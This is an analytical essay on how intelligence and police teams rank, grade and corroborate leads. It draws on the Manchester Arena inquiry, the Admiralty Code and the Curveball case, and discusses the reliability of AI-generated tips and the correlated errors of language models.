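Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, was one of the 20,000. David Anderson, a barrister who examined MI5's handling of that year's attacks for the government, reported that officers had opened a file on Abedi in 2014 because they thought he might be a man seen with another suspect. They closed it a few months later, after deciding he was not that man. In October 2015 they opened another file on him and closed it the same day.

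In the months before the attack, MI5 received two more pieces of intelligence about him. Their content remains secret, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry maintains secrecy over two pieces of intelligence*. MI5 officially said its officers had judged that neither was about terrorism. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, heard from the officers and concluded that this wasn't an "accurate picture". One officer had thought one of the pieces might be a pressing national security concern, but didn't discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up the same day, according to the Irish Examiner's *Manchester Arena bombing 'might have been prevented', inquiry finds*.

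Saunders found that MI5 missed the chance to take a potentially important investigative step because of this delay. Abedi had returned from Libya four days before the attack, and Saunders thought officers might have followed him to the car where he kept his explosives. He found a "realistic possibility" that MI5 could have obtained intelligence leading to preventive action, according to 5 Essex's *Manchester Arena Inquiry report finds a missed opportunity* (2023). MI5 also failed to share intelligence with counter-terrorism police in the north-west, according to ITV News' *'Significant missed opportunities' to take action to stop Manchester Arena bombing* (2023).

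Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most inquiries because Saunders relied partly on what an officer remembered thinking at the time, not only on how the intelligence looked after the bombing. Outsiders still can't judge how strong the item was, but the officer's worry was enough to justify a few minutes' conversation. Colleagues couldn't rank the item against their other work until the officer wrote the report.

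MI5 was also too slow to review the results of a data search. It ran the search in early 2017 to find closed subjects of interest who might have become dangerous again. Anderson reported that Abedi was one of a small number picked out for a closer look. Officers had scheduled a meeting to discuss the results for 31 May, nine days after the attack.

### A ranking rule

The FBI and MI5 procedures both ask staff to weigh how likely a threat is and how serious it would be. A simple ranking rule combines these with the time a check takes:

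$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times H}{t}$$

Analysts can score each lead as *pH*/*t*, where *p* is the chance that the lead is real, *H* is the harm the team could avoid if it is, and *t* is the number of minutes needed to check it. The score is the harm the team can expect to avoid per minute of work. When there isn't time to check everything, working from the highest score down avoids roughly the most harm possible that day, provided that no single check takes up much of it.

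This example uses three of the invented team's 2,000 daily leads. The points for harm are on an arbitrary scale that the team's managers would have to agree on.

| Lead | Chance it is real | Harm avoided if real | Minutes to check | Expected harm avoided | Priority (points per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen van is parked in a named street | 30% | 20 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| A warehouse holds stolen explosives | 5% | 400 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
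| A group plans to poison a reservoir | 1% | 20,000 | 600 | 200 | 0.33 |

The reservoir lead has by far the largest expected harm but comes last because it takes ten hours to check. The team has 4,320 minutes of checking time a day. If higher-scoring leads fill that time every day, nobody will ever check the reservoir lead.

This may be right, because in ten hours the team could check 30 leads like the warehouse one and expect to avoid 600 points of harm instead of 200. But the ranking depends heavily on the 1%, which is a guess. At 4%, the reservoir lead would score 1.33 and come first, and no analyst can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance of something so rare.

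The team can often move a slow lead up the list by splitting its check into steps. Suppose the team spends the first 30 minutes of the reservoir check finding out whether the named people exist and know each other. If real leads always pass this test and 10% of false ones do, only about 11% of such leads will need the other 570 minutes. The average check then takes about 92 minutes instead of 600, which raises the score from 0.33 to about 2.2. The lead moves from last place to first with no change in its estimated likelihood or seriousness.

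Some serious leads have no quick first step. A manager can reserve part of the team's time for these leads, for example by assigning one of the twelve analysts to them, or can set a maximum wait after which somebody must look at a lead whatever its score. Either option will usually reduce the number of real leads the team finds, and a manager who chooses one should accept that openly.

Lower-priority work can wait a long time, as it has at the FBI. In 2017 the bureau reviewed terrorism assessments it had closed between 2014 and 2016 and decided that 6% needed more work. Field offices left nearly 40% of these untouched for 18 months. Staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that handling old assessments on top of new ones was onerous. When headquarters looked again at the neglected assessments, it found that two-thirds needed more investigation, and some led to new cases. The inspector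 general found a similar problem in the FBI's handling of child sexual abuse allegations. Auditors flagged 42 incidents, or 13% of those they examined, as possibly needing immediate attention, including some with no recent investigative activity.

The harm in the formula can also change within hours. A tip about an attack planned for tonight will have no value tomorrow, but a tip about a fraud that has run for years will lose little value over a few days. When two leads have similar scores, the team should check the one that will lose its value sooner first.

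AI-generated leads expose another weakness, because the analyst's estimate of *H* starts from the harm described in the lead, and a chatbot can generate a false report of a massacre as easily as one of a stolen van. If analysts raise *H* to match the claim without adjusting *p*, the most extreme false claims will go to the top of the queue. Analysts should estimate *p* from how often similar claims have turned out to be true, and give the claimed harm full weight only if something besides the lead's text supports it.

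### When a lead is worth checking at all

A ranking puts leads in order but doesn't tell the team where to stop. If a check costs *C* and missing a real lead costs *M*, the check is worth making when

$$p > \frac{C}{q \times M}$$

where *q* is the chance that the check will recognise a real lead in time for somebody to act.

Suppose 20 minutes of an analyst's time costs $20, a missed lead costs $200,000 and checks never fail. Any lead with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real would be worth checking. All 2,000 of the hypothetical team's daily leads would probably qualify, but the team can check only 216. If *M* is large enough, the formula supports Robert Mueller's policy at the FBI that no lead should go unaddressed.

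In a busy team, the main drawback of checking a lead is that another goes unchecked, and the $20 doesn't include this. Suppose the lowest-scoring lead that the team has time for each day is worth 0.5 points a minute. Spending 20 minutes on a different lead then gives up 10 points. If the team would lose 400 points by missing the warehouse lead, that lead is worth checking only if its chance of being real is above 2.5%, so at 5% it is worth checking. If a check recognises only 80% of real leads, the threshold rises to about 3.1%. The threshold also rises as more good leads arrive, because each minute becomes more valuable, so a lead worth checking in a quiet week may not be worth checking in a busy one.

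Checks can also hurt people. An FBI interview may frighten an innocent person or make them lose a job, and most people named in weak leads are innocent. A team should add this expected harm to *C*, which makes an interview harder to justify than a database search. The team can therefore reasonably run a search on a lead with a 1% chance of being real but wait for more evidence before interviewing anyone.

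The January 2018 call was well above any plausible threshold for investigating. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a school shooting would justify a day of an agent's time, and the caller had given reason to think the chance was much higher.

### How waiting times grow

A real lead can lose its value while it waits, and waiting times rise much faster than most managers expect. For the simplest kind of queue, the average time from a lead's arrival to the end of its check is

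$$W = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

with both rates in leads per hour. A team that can check ten leads an hour and receives eight will take an average of half an hour to finish with each one. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it will take two hours. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth, but the delay has quadrupled. At 9.9 an hour the average is ten hours, and if arrivals reach capacity, the queue keeps growing.

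The delay comes from uneven arrivals. In a quiet hour the team runs out of leads, and it can't save the idle time for later. In a busy hour a backlog forms, and a team already working at 95% of its capacity has little left to clear it.

The formula assumes that leads arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one checker, or a team working as one, takes them from a single queue without skipping any, and that most checks are short but a few are very long. If every check took exactly six minutes, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be about one hour instead of two. These are long-run averages, which the queue can take days to reach, so waits would be shorter for a team that starts each morning with no backlog. They would be longer if leads arrived in bursts, for example after an attack in the news.

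AI-generated leads delay the checking of real ones, even if every AI-generated lead is false and easy to dismiss. If a team that receives eight leads an hour starts receiving another 1.5 an hour, and these take as long to check as the others, every real lead will take two hours instead of half an hour. The invented team is much worse off without a filter, because it receives about nine times as many leads as it can check. It has to discard most of them unchecked, and a ranking only determines which ones.

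Checking urgent leads first helps a great deal as long as few leads are labeled urgent. Suppose one of the 9.5 leads that arrive each hour is urgent, and the team always takes it next. Under the same assumptions, the average time for an urgent lead falls from two hours to about 12 minutes, while the average for the others rises by only 13 minutes. If staff label eight of the 9.5 as urgent, an urgent lead takes about 35 minutes on average and the rest take more than nine and a half hours.

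How well the FBI's 24-hour rule for threats to life works depends on how strictly the intake centre applies that label. The bureau had already overused a similar label, "Action", on the Stellar Wind leads. A call taker who fears another Parkland has good reason to mark a doubtful tip as a threat to life, but if every call taker does this, the most urgent tips will wait longer.

### When to stop checking

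An analyst checking a lead can nearly always find something else to look up. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, give a way to decide whether looking it up is worth the time. They developed the method for NASA flight engineers, who had to watch dozens of readings from the Space Shuttle's engines. If a fault appeared while an engine was firing, leaving the engine on could mean losing the Shuttle, but shutting it down too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. Reading more data might improve the engineers' decision, but it also took time.

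In their approach, new information has value only if it could change what the person does. If the engineer would shut down the engine whatever the next reading was, the reading is worth nothing. Otherwise, its value is the improvement in the expected outcome, minus the losses caused by delay:

$$\text{net value} = \text{expected outcome of deciding later with it} - \text{expected outcome of deciding now}$$

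Suppose an anonymous caller says there is a bomb in a railway station, and the police think there is a 5% chance that this is true. An evacuation would do 100 points of harm, and a bomb in a full station would do 10,000. The expected harm from doing nothing is 500 points, so if the police have to decide now, they should evacuate.

The police could first spend ten minutes testing a detail in the caller's story. Suppose true stories always pass the test and 20% of false ones do. The test then has a 76% chance of exposing the call as false and avoiding an evacuation, so it is worth 76 points before accounting for the delay. If a real bomb would have a 2% chance of exploding during those ten minutes, the delay reduces that value by 10 points and the police should run the test. If the chance is 20%, the delay reduces it by 100 points and they should evacuate immediately.

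A weaker test could be worthless even if it caused no delay. The police should evacuate whenever the chance of a bomb is above 1%. If even the most reassuring result would only lower their estimate from 5% to 2%, they would evacuate whatever the test showed, so they have no reason to run it.

The call taker in January 2018 faced a similar choice. She already had enough information to justify sending the call to Miami, and more questions were unlikely to change that. But before closing it, she needed to ask about anything that might have changed her mind, such as where Cruz kept his weapons and which school the caller meant. A team can write this difference into its rules by letting one person pass a lead on but requiring a written reason and a second person's agreement to close a serious one. The supervisor in this case gave a second opinion, but nobody could examine it because there was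 no written reason.

Few analysts have time to work out expected values for every lead, so many teams use a time limit. *After the Breach* (Rao, 2024), a survey of how companies respond to computer attacks, gives 15 minutes per alert as an example. A limit prevents one puzzling lead from taking up the morning, but an analyst may drop a lead that one more phone call would have settled.

Analysts would do better to score the lead again when they reach the limit, using the current chance that it is real and only the minutes still needed. Suppose 20 minutes of work on the warehouse lead has raised its chance of being real from 5% to 10%, but the analyst needs another 40 minutes to be sure. Its score is still 1.0, twice the score of the last lead the team has time for, so the analyst should continue. If the chance has instead fallen to 2%, the score is only 0.2, and the analyst should stop and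 record what remains unchecked, so that a colleague who later receives a second tip about the warehouse will know where to begin.

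## Grading the source and the claim

The priority score depends on *p*, the chance that a lead is real. Before checking a lead, an analyst has to estimate *p* from the lead's source and what it claims. Intelligence officers often record these two judgments as a letter and a number, such as B2, using the Admiralty Code. British naval intelligence developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The letter reflects the source's history and the number reflects the specific report, according to pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*.

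### The two scales

Dragos quotes the definitions from NATO's January 2003 standard for intelligence reports. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true if it carried only one of these grades. The last column of each table gives their average answers.

| Source | Label | When a source gets this grade | Captains' average |
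|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | It is tried and trusted | 86% |
| B | Usually reliable | It has been right before, but some doubt remains in this case | 73% |
| C | Fairly reliable | Officers have used it occasionally and have some confidence in it | 57% |
| D | Not usually reliable | It has been unreliable more often than not | 36% |
| E | Unreliable | It has proved unworthy of any confidence | 18% |
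| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Nobody has used it before | Not asked |

| Information | Label | When a report gets this grade | Captains' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | It certainly comes from a different source than the existing information | 93% |
| 2 | Probably true | Its independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough | 79% |
| 3 | Possibly true | It lacks confirmation but fits the target's known behaviour | 61% |
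| 4 | Doubtful | It tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour | 38% |
| 5 | Improbable | It contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour | 21% |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is nothing known to compare it with | Not asked |

F and 6 mean that the grader doesn't know, so they aren't the worst grades even though they come last. Graders are supposed to choose the letter and number independently, so a usually reliable source can send a report that deserves a B6.

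Suppose an informant at the docks tells the police that a warehouse holds stolen explosives. Nine of his twelve earlier reports turned out to be true. He fits a B better than a C because he has been right more than occasionally. Three failures in twelve are too many for an A, and he has been right too often for a D or an E. He isn't an F because the police know him.

The officer chooses the number by comparing the claim with what the police already know. A quarry lost some explosives last month, and the warehouse's tenant has handled stolen goods before. That is enough information to rule out a 6, and none of it conflicts with the claim, which rules out 4 and 5. Nobody else has reported explosives there, so it can't be a 1. The tenant's history makes the claim plausible, but no earlier report links him to explosives, so the officer chooses 3 over 2 and the report becomes B3.

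A colleague could reasonably have chosen 2, because the standard doesn't define how likely a claim must be to count as "sufficiently established". If a delivery driver with no connection to the informant later describes the same crates, the claim's grade improves to 1 and the source's grade stays at B. If the landlord's records suggest that the tenant moved out in spring, the claim's grade drops to 4 or 5.

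### How officers use the grades

In practice, officers rarely separate the two judgments this carefully. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968, and Samet summarises their results. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching pair, such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%.

Matching pairs can be correct, since good sources do send more true reports. But a grade that most reports share is nearly useless for triage. If three-quarters of the invented team's 2,000 daily leads were graded B2, the grade couldn't help the team choose 216 of them. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel have suggested that graders favor B2 to protect themselves, because it sounds positive but not overconfident.

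In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace checked the grades given by officers on an intelligence course against their school's answers. The officers' letters differed from the school's roughly one time in seven, and their numbers about half the time. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to guide them to the right grade, didn't help.

### How people read the grades

Samet's captains were close to finishing an intelligence course, and 21 of them had already used the scales at work. They agreed closely on how the codes ranked but disagreed widely about how likely a report with a given grade was to be true. Their estimates ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". If *p* is 80% instead of 40%, a lead's priority score doubles, so two analysts could read the same grade and put the lead in very different places in the queue.

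The captains also gave the number much more weight than the letter. A one-level drop in the number lowered their estimate by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the letter. They gave E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, about a 75% chance of being true, and A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, 38%. Rating E1 higher is sensible if somebody really has confirmed the report. Nearly all the captains said they would choose the number if they could know only one of the two.

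Only ten of the 37 captains treated the scales as unrelated, as the army manual required. The other 27 expected a report with a good letter to have a good number too. An officer who expects this may give a report a 2 partly because its source is a B. If a reader then raises the estimate because of the B, the source's record is counted twice.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*. Each person saw six codes with no report attached and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be and how likely they would be to use it.

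Both grades had large effects of about equal size. On generalised eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the letter scored 0.51 and the number 0.48 among analysts, compared with 0.27 and 0.26 among the public. Analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.27), and they showed no clear preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they preferred the code with the better source in all three pairs. A team should therefore decide whether it is asking about accuracy or trust, because the two questions can produce different rankings of the same leads.

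### Do conflicting grades make judgments less stable?

Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts were more consistent when they repeated their own ratings if the two grades matched than if the grades conflicted. That seems plausible, because a reader of A5 has to reconcile two opposite signals. But Kelly and colleagues, who had people rate the same codes twice and used a different formula to score the changes, didn't confirm the finding.

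The analysts were steadiest on moderate mismatches, such as A3 or C1. They were less steady on the extreme mismatches, A5 and E1 (*d* = 0.28), and least steady on the matching codes, A1 and E5 (*d* = 0.65 compared with moderate mismatches). The degree of agreement between the grades had a small effect on the analysts' steadiness (generalised eta squared = 0.04) and a smaller one on the public's (0.01). The only clear difference among the public was that they were steadier on moderate mismatches than on extreme ones (*d* = 0.24).

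The choice of formula matters because people rate A1 near the top of the scale and E5 near the bottom. The 2023 formula tended to produce smaller errors for such extreme ratings, while the newer one mildly penalises them, so both could distort the result. Comparing codes with similar average ratings is fairer. When Kelly and colleagues did this with the 2023 data, the matching code C3 had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

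Kelly and colleagues attribute to Samet the finding that captains were ambiguous or inconsistent in a third of cases, meaning that they didn't give the higher probability to the report they had picked as more likely to be true. Samet's army report doesn't contain this figure. It describes each captain as fairly consistent and disagreement between captains as the larger problem.

### Discounting an unreliable source

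People tend to misuse information about a source's reliability, even when they have a precise figure for it. In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, Johnson (1974) gave a puzzle about two urns to 22 US soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. One urn held mostly red balls and the other mostly blue, in mirror-image proportions. An agent reported the colours of balls drawn from one urn, but lied a stated percentage of the time. The soldiers had to say which urn the balls had more likely come from and give the odds.

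If a share *d* of the balls in the red urn are red, and the agent tells the truth with probability *r*, then one report of a red ball should give these odds for the red urn:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{rd + (1-r)(1-d)}{r(1-d) + (1-r)d}$$

With 95 red balls in 100 and an honest agent, the odds are 19 to 1. If the agent tells the truth only 60% of the time, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1, or a 59% chance, because that agent is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. But nearly all the soldiers said they had worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied by the agent's reliability. That method multiplies 19 by 0.6 and gives odds of 11.4 to 1, or a 92% chance.

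The soldiers' answers were less extreme because their starting odds were usually too low, so they were generally too cautious with reliable agents and too confident in the 60% reliable one. Johnson noted that they missed that a drop in reliability should weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence. An analyst who reads a dramatic lead from a doubtful source could easily make the same mistake, lowering the estimate slightly when the source's unreliability justifies removing most of it.

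In the puzzle, a lying agent could only name the other colour, but in real work a false lead can allege almost anything. Two unreliable sources who invent stories separately are unlikely to invent the same one, so a specific claim that two sources make independently may deserve more weight than this formula gives it.

Analysts may also fail to revise a judgment when a source's grade changes. In two studies, intelligence analysts received new information about how reliable their sources were. The first study used a few items and two levels of reliability, and the second used more sources and five levels. The analysts seemed less likely to change their judgments much when they had more to read, but because the scale also changed, it's unclear which caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that a team shouldn't rely on memory when a data feed turns out to be faulty. Software should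 find every open lead that used the feed and send those leads back for regrading.

### Grading an AI-generated lead

Giving an AI model a single letter grade, as if it were an informant, hides differences in the reliability of its leads. If an honest dock worker and a prankster use the same chatbot, a grade that averages the two will be too low for the dock worker's leads and too high for the prankster's. A single grade would also be misleading for a vision model that reads some kinds of image better than others.

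Samet suggested keeping separate reliability records for the different kinds of information that one source supplies. For AI, it is useful to make each record even narrower, covering one version of a model, working under one set of instructions on one kind of data, and producing one type of lead. If any of these changes, the team has a source it knows less about.

An unknown sender's lead should start as F6, however well it reads. The source gets an F because nobody at the agency has used the sender before. The claim's 6 should be provisional, because NATO's standard reserves that grade for claims that an analyst can't compare with anything known, and nobody has tried to compare this one yet. After the comparison, the lead might become an F3 or an F5. A stated confidence of 95% shouldn't change either grade, because a chatbot can write that as easily as any other sentence.

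The test for a 3 is whether the claim fits what the agency already knows. Analysts will be tempted to give a polished lead a 3 just because its story is coherent, and a chatbot can pass even the proper test by mixing in true details. True claims can also get poor grades because they are surprising. In October 1973, a report that Egypt was about to attack would have conflicted with Israeli intelligence's settled view of Egyptian behaviour, so an officer who followed the definitions could have given it a 4 or a 5. Readers should take a 4 or a 5 as a sign that a claim is surprising, which may be a reason to check it if the claim is serious.

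Readers may also mistake F for a bad grade like E. A source earns an E by being unreliable, but an F source may be a frightened witness writing for the first time. The captains in Samet's study thought a report from an F source was more than twice as likely to carry a 5 as a 1. That pessimism may be justified for an open tip line where most leads are false, but an F6 lead should still start at the base rate for its type.

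The data behind an AI-generated lead needs its own grade. Suppose a model translates posts from a local forum and flags one that mentions explosives. The forum user may rate a D even if the model translates nearly everything correctly. If 60% of posts by similar users are true and the model translates 90% of posts correctly, only 54% of posts will be both true and correctly translated, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. A single letter wouldn't show whether the problem came from the user or the translation. The analyst could instead record "post: D; translation: 90% correct in tests; claim: 3".

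An agent's web search log may list a dozen pages of very different quality, and the analyst should grade the ones that the claim depends on. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* warns that people can take over or spoof a website, so a page that was reliable six months ago may not be reliable now, and its old grade may not be safe to reuse. If the model cites nothing, the analyst should record that there is no underlying source to grade.

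### Using a measured record

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything the analyst knows, including the source. The agency would keep the source's track record separately. NATO analysts had already argued for numbers in 1970, partly because officers who speak different languages can all understand them. NATO's 2003 standard still used the letters.

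Others would keep categories but make them more descriptive. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) offers a formal method for sorting messages this way. Kelly and colleagues describe a scheme by Icard that combines three kinds of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three kinds of content (true, indeterminate or false). "Imprecise" would be a better label than "unreliable" for a model that misreads a photograph, but a team still couldn't use the scheme to decide which of two imprecise leads to check first.

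A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the leads given a 60% probability turn out to be true. A person rarely grades enough leads of one type to test this, but a model may score thousands. The table shows an invented record for a model that scores leads about stolen vehicles. The team checked a random sample of leads at each stated probability. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for the true rate.

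| Model's stated probability | Leads checked | True | Share true | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1–6% |
| 30% | 100 | 15 | 15% | 9–23% |
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 40% | 29–53% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49–94% |

This model overstates its probabilities, but it ranks the leads well, so the team can still use it. When it gives a lead a 60% probability, the analyst should enter about 40% in the priority score. The ten leads at 90% are too few to show whether the model overstates that probability too. The sample has to be random, because analysts who check only the leads they find convincing will probably overestimate the model's accuracy.

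The team should also check whether true leads get higher scores than false ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. If 1% of all leads are real, a model that gives every lead a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated but no help with triage.

Analysts also need to agree on what counts as true, such as whether ordinary bugs count in a queue like curl's. A true lead isn't always useful. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) lists three tests that agencies apply to finished analysis: whether it was accurate, whether it met professional standards, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle considers all three imperfect.

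### Old records and rare leads

A model's track record loses value when the model changes. A vendor may update a model several times a year, and a new version may be better on most leads but worse on the type that matters to the team. Before switching, the team can test the new version on old leads whose outcomes are known. This takes far less time than checking new leads, but the results may overstate the model's accuracy if its training data included news reports of how those cases ended.

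The record can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose chatbots double the number of incoming leads and all the new ones are false. If the model scores the new false leads much like the old ones, the odds that a lead is real halve at every stated probability. Leads it marks as 60% would then be true about 25% of the time, down from 40%. Leads can also become more reliable. At curl, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities roughly tripled in under a year, so a maintainer who relied on the older figure would have badly underrated the new reports. Teams should give recent checks more weight, even though this leaves fewer cases to judge from.

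Having few cases is a much harder problem for rare leads. If a team checks *n* leads of one type and finds that all of them are false, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the true rate at

$$\text{upper limit} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 30 false leads about poisoned reservoirs, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. The team would need about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. At ten hours a check, that is 3,000 hours, or nearly 42 days of work for all twelve analysts. Few towns will ever receive 300 such leads, and by the time one did, the model would have changed many times.

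To get more cases, the team can pool similar leads, for example by combining reservoir plots with other threats to poison food or water, or share results with other agencies. But the combined rate may not fit any one type of lead. If most of the pooled cases are threats against restaurants, the rate may be a poor guide to reservoir plots. For the rarest leads, an accurate record will show a wide range, such as "between 0% and 10%", and the analyst will have to decide mainly based on the possible harm and whether a quick first test is available.

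## Comparing reports that conflict or share an origin

A grade describes one report. When several reports make the same claim, the analyst must also judge how much each one adds, which depends mostly on where its sender got the information. Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that didn't get the claim from the first source. Reports share an origin if they all go back to one person, dataset or model.

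### The arithmetic of corroboration

Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies the odds by five. One report raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Two reports raise them to 25 to 99, or about 20%, and three reports raise them to 125 to 99, or about 56%.

Now suppose that one person made the report and two others repeated it. Those two would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so their reports multiply the odds by one, and the chance that it is true stays at about 5%.

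Often the analyst doesn't know whether a later sender copied an earlier one. Say a source who forms their own view would report the claim 50% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, and let *c* be the chance that a later sender simply copied. Each later report then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{c + (1-c) \times 0.5}{c + (1-c) \times 0.1}$$

| Chance that each later report is a copy | Each later report multiplies the odds by | Chance the claim is true after three reports |
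|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 56% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 40% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 9% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 5% |

Even a small chance of copying makes later reports much weaker evidence. People who form their own view rarely report a false claim, so when a claim is false, copying would account for about a third of the later reports of it even at *c* = 5%. The formula assumes that copiers always pass the claim on, so the effect is smaller if they repeat only some of what they read.

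Agreement on an unlikely detail is much stronger evidence than agreement on a likely one. In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker imagines two people who can't remember a seven-digit code and are asked to guess. Two random guesses have a one in ten million chance of matching, so if both people give the same number, the analyst can learn the code even though neither believes their own answer. On a yes-or-no question, two random guesses would match half the time. The analyst still has to rule out other explanations for a match, such as a well-known taxi number that both people remembered. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence in this respect, because they tend to give the same few numbers when users ask for a random one.

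Independence concerns the information in the reports, and sources can influence each other without sharing any. Tucker gives the example of witnesses who have sworn each other to secrecy. If detectives tell one witness that another has talked, but not what was said, that witness's statement can still corroborate the earlier one. But people who have never met may tell the same false story because they want the same thing. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its intelligence service relied on Maronite sources who promised that the population would welcome Israeli troops. These sources had an interest in saying so, and more sources with the same interest would have added little evidence.

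### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied heavily on a claim, which they attributed to multiple sources, that Iraq was making them in mobile laboratories. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on the failure, found in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) that the claim came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who was seeking asylum in Germany.

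German intelligence officers interviewed him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, a US military organisation that collected information from people. US agencies had almost no direct contact with him until March 2004.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA declared them fabricated in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own report in October 2003 |
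| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Defense HUMINT Service had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
| A fourth source | 1 | The commission considered this source problematic too |

About a hundred reports came from only four people, one of whom the Defense HUMINT Service had discredited five months before the agencies published their estimate. The CIA later found no sign that the exile group had directed Curveball, so the other reports may not have been copies of his. But even independent sources can all be wrong, especially when they share a motive.

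Officials also stated the claim with more certainty as they passed it on. In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested production, but that they couldn't confirm it. In an October 2001 report, the CIA judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the mobile units. By "credible", the analysts apparently meant that Curveball's account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have thought they trusted him.

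Much of the apparent confirmation would have looked the same whether the source's story was true or false. A CIA memo from December 2002 listed, among other points in his favour, that buildings he had described existed and that US contractors had found his design workable. But a fabricator who knew the area and understood engineering would have got those right too, so they should have barely raised the odds that he was telling the truth. At a meeting that month, a CIA group chief made a similar objection, arguing that the evidence showed only that he had been to the place. An analyst who knew the case much better argued the opposite and won.

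Few people knew how much depended on Curveball. When a German official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, the chief thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other reporting. The Defense HUMINT Service considered itself a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe Curveball. The WMD Commission also criticised the president's daily intelligence briefing because frequent items on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

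A team can check for this problem by asking what evidence would remain without its main source. In this case, a CIA aide told the commission that there would be one other human source, "but not much more".

The agencies also failed to withdraw bad reports. The Defense HUMINT Service sent out its notice about the exile group's source but didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, and by July 2002 they were using the report again. Secretary of State Colin Powell used it at the United Nations in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the meetings to prepare the speech but didn't realise the information came from that source.

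### How AI creates shared origins

In the Curveball case, the agencies could have counted the people behind the reports, but that check can fail when many people use the same chatbot. If 50 members of the public ask it about a rumour and each sends the police its answer, the police receive 50 differently worded tips from real people, which may all contain the same invented detail. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues found this kind of repetition in a 2025 study of AI-written code, which often refers to software packages that don't exist. When they repeated prompts that had produced an invented package name, the model gave the same name in all ten attempts 43% of the time.

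Asking a different company's model to check a lead helps less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models in another dataset, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A team that switches to better models should therefore see fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be the same across models.

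Brand names are a poor guide to whether AI models are independent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A team may gain little by polling several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. If the 15 models had made independent mistakes, a majority would have been right more than 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always select it.

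*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. When a team averages *n* equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

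$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

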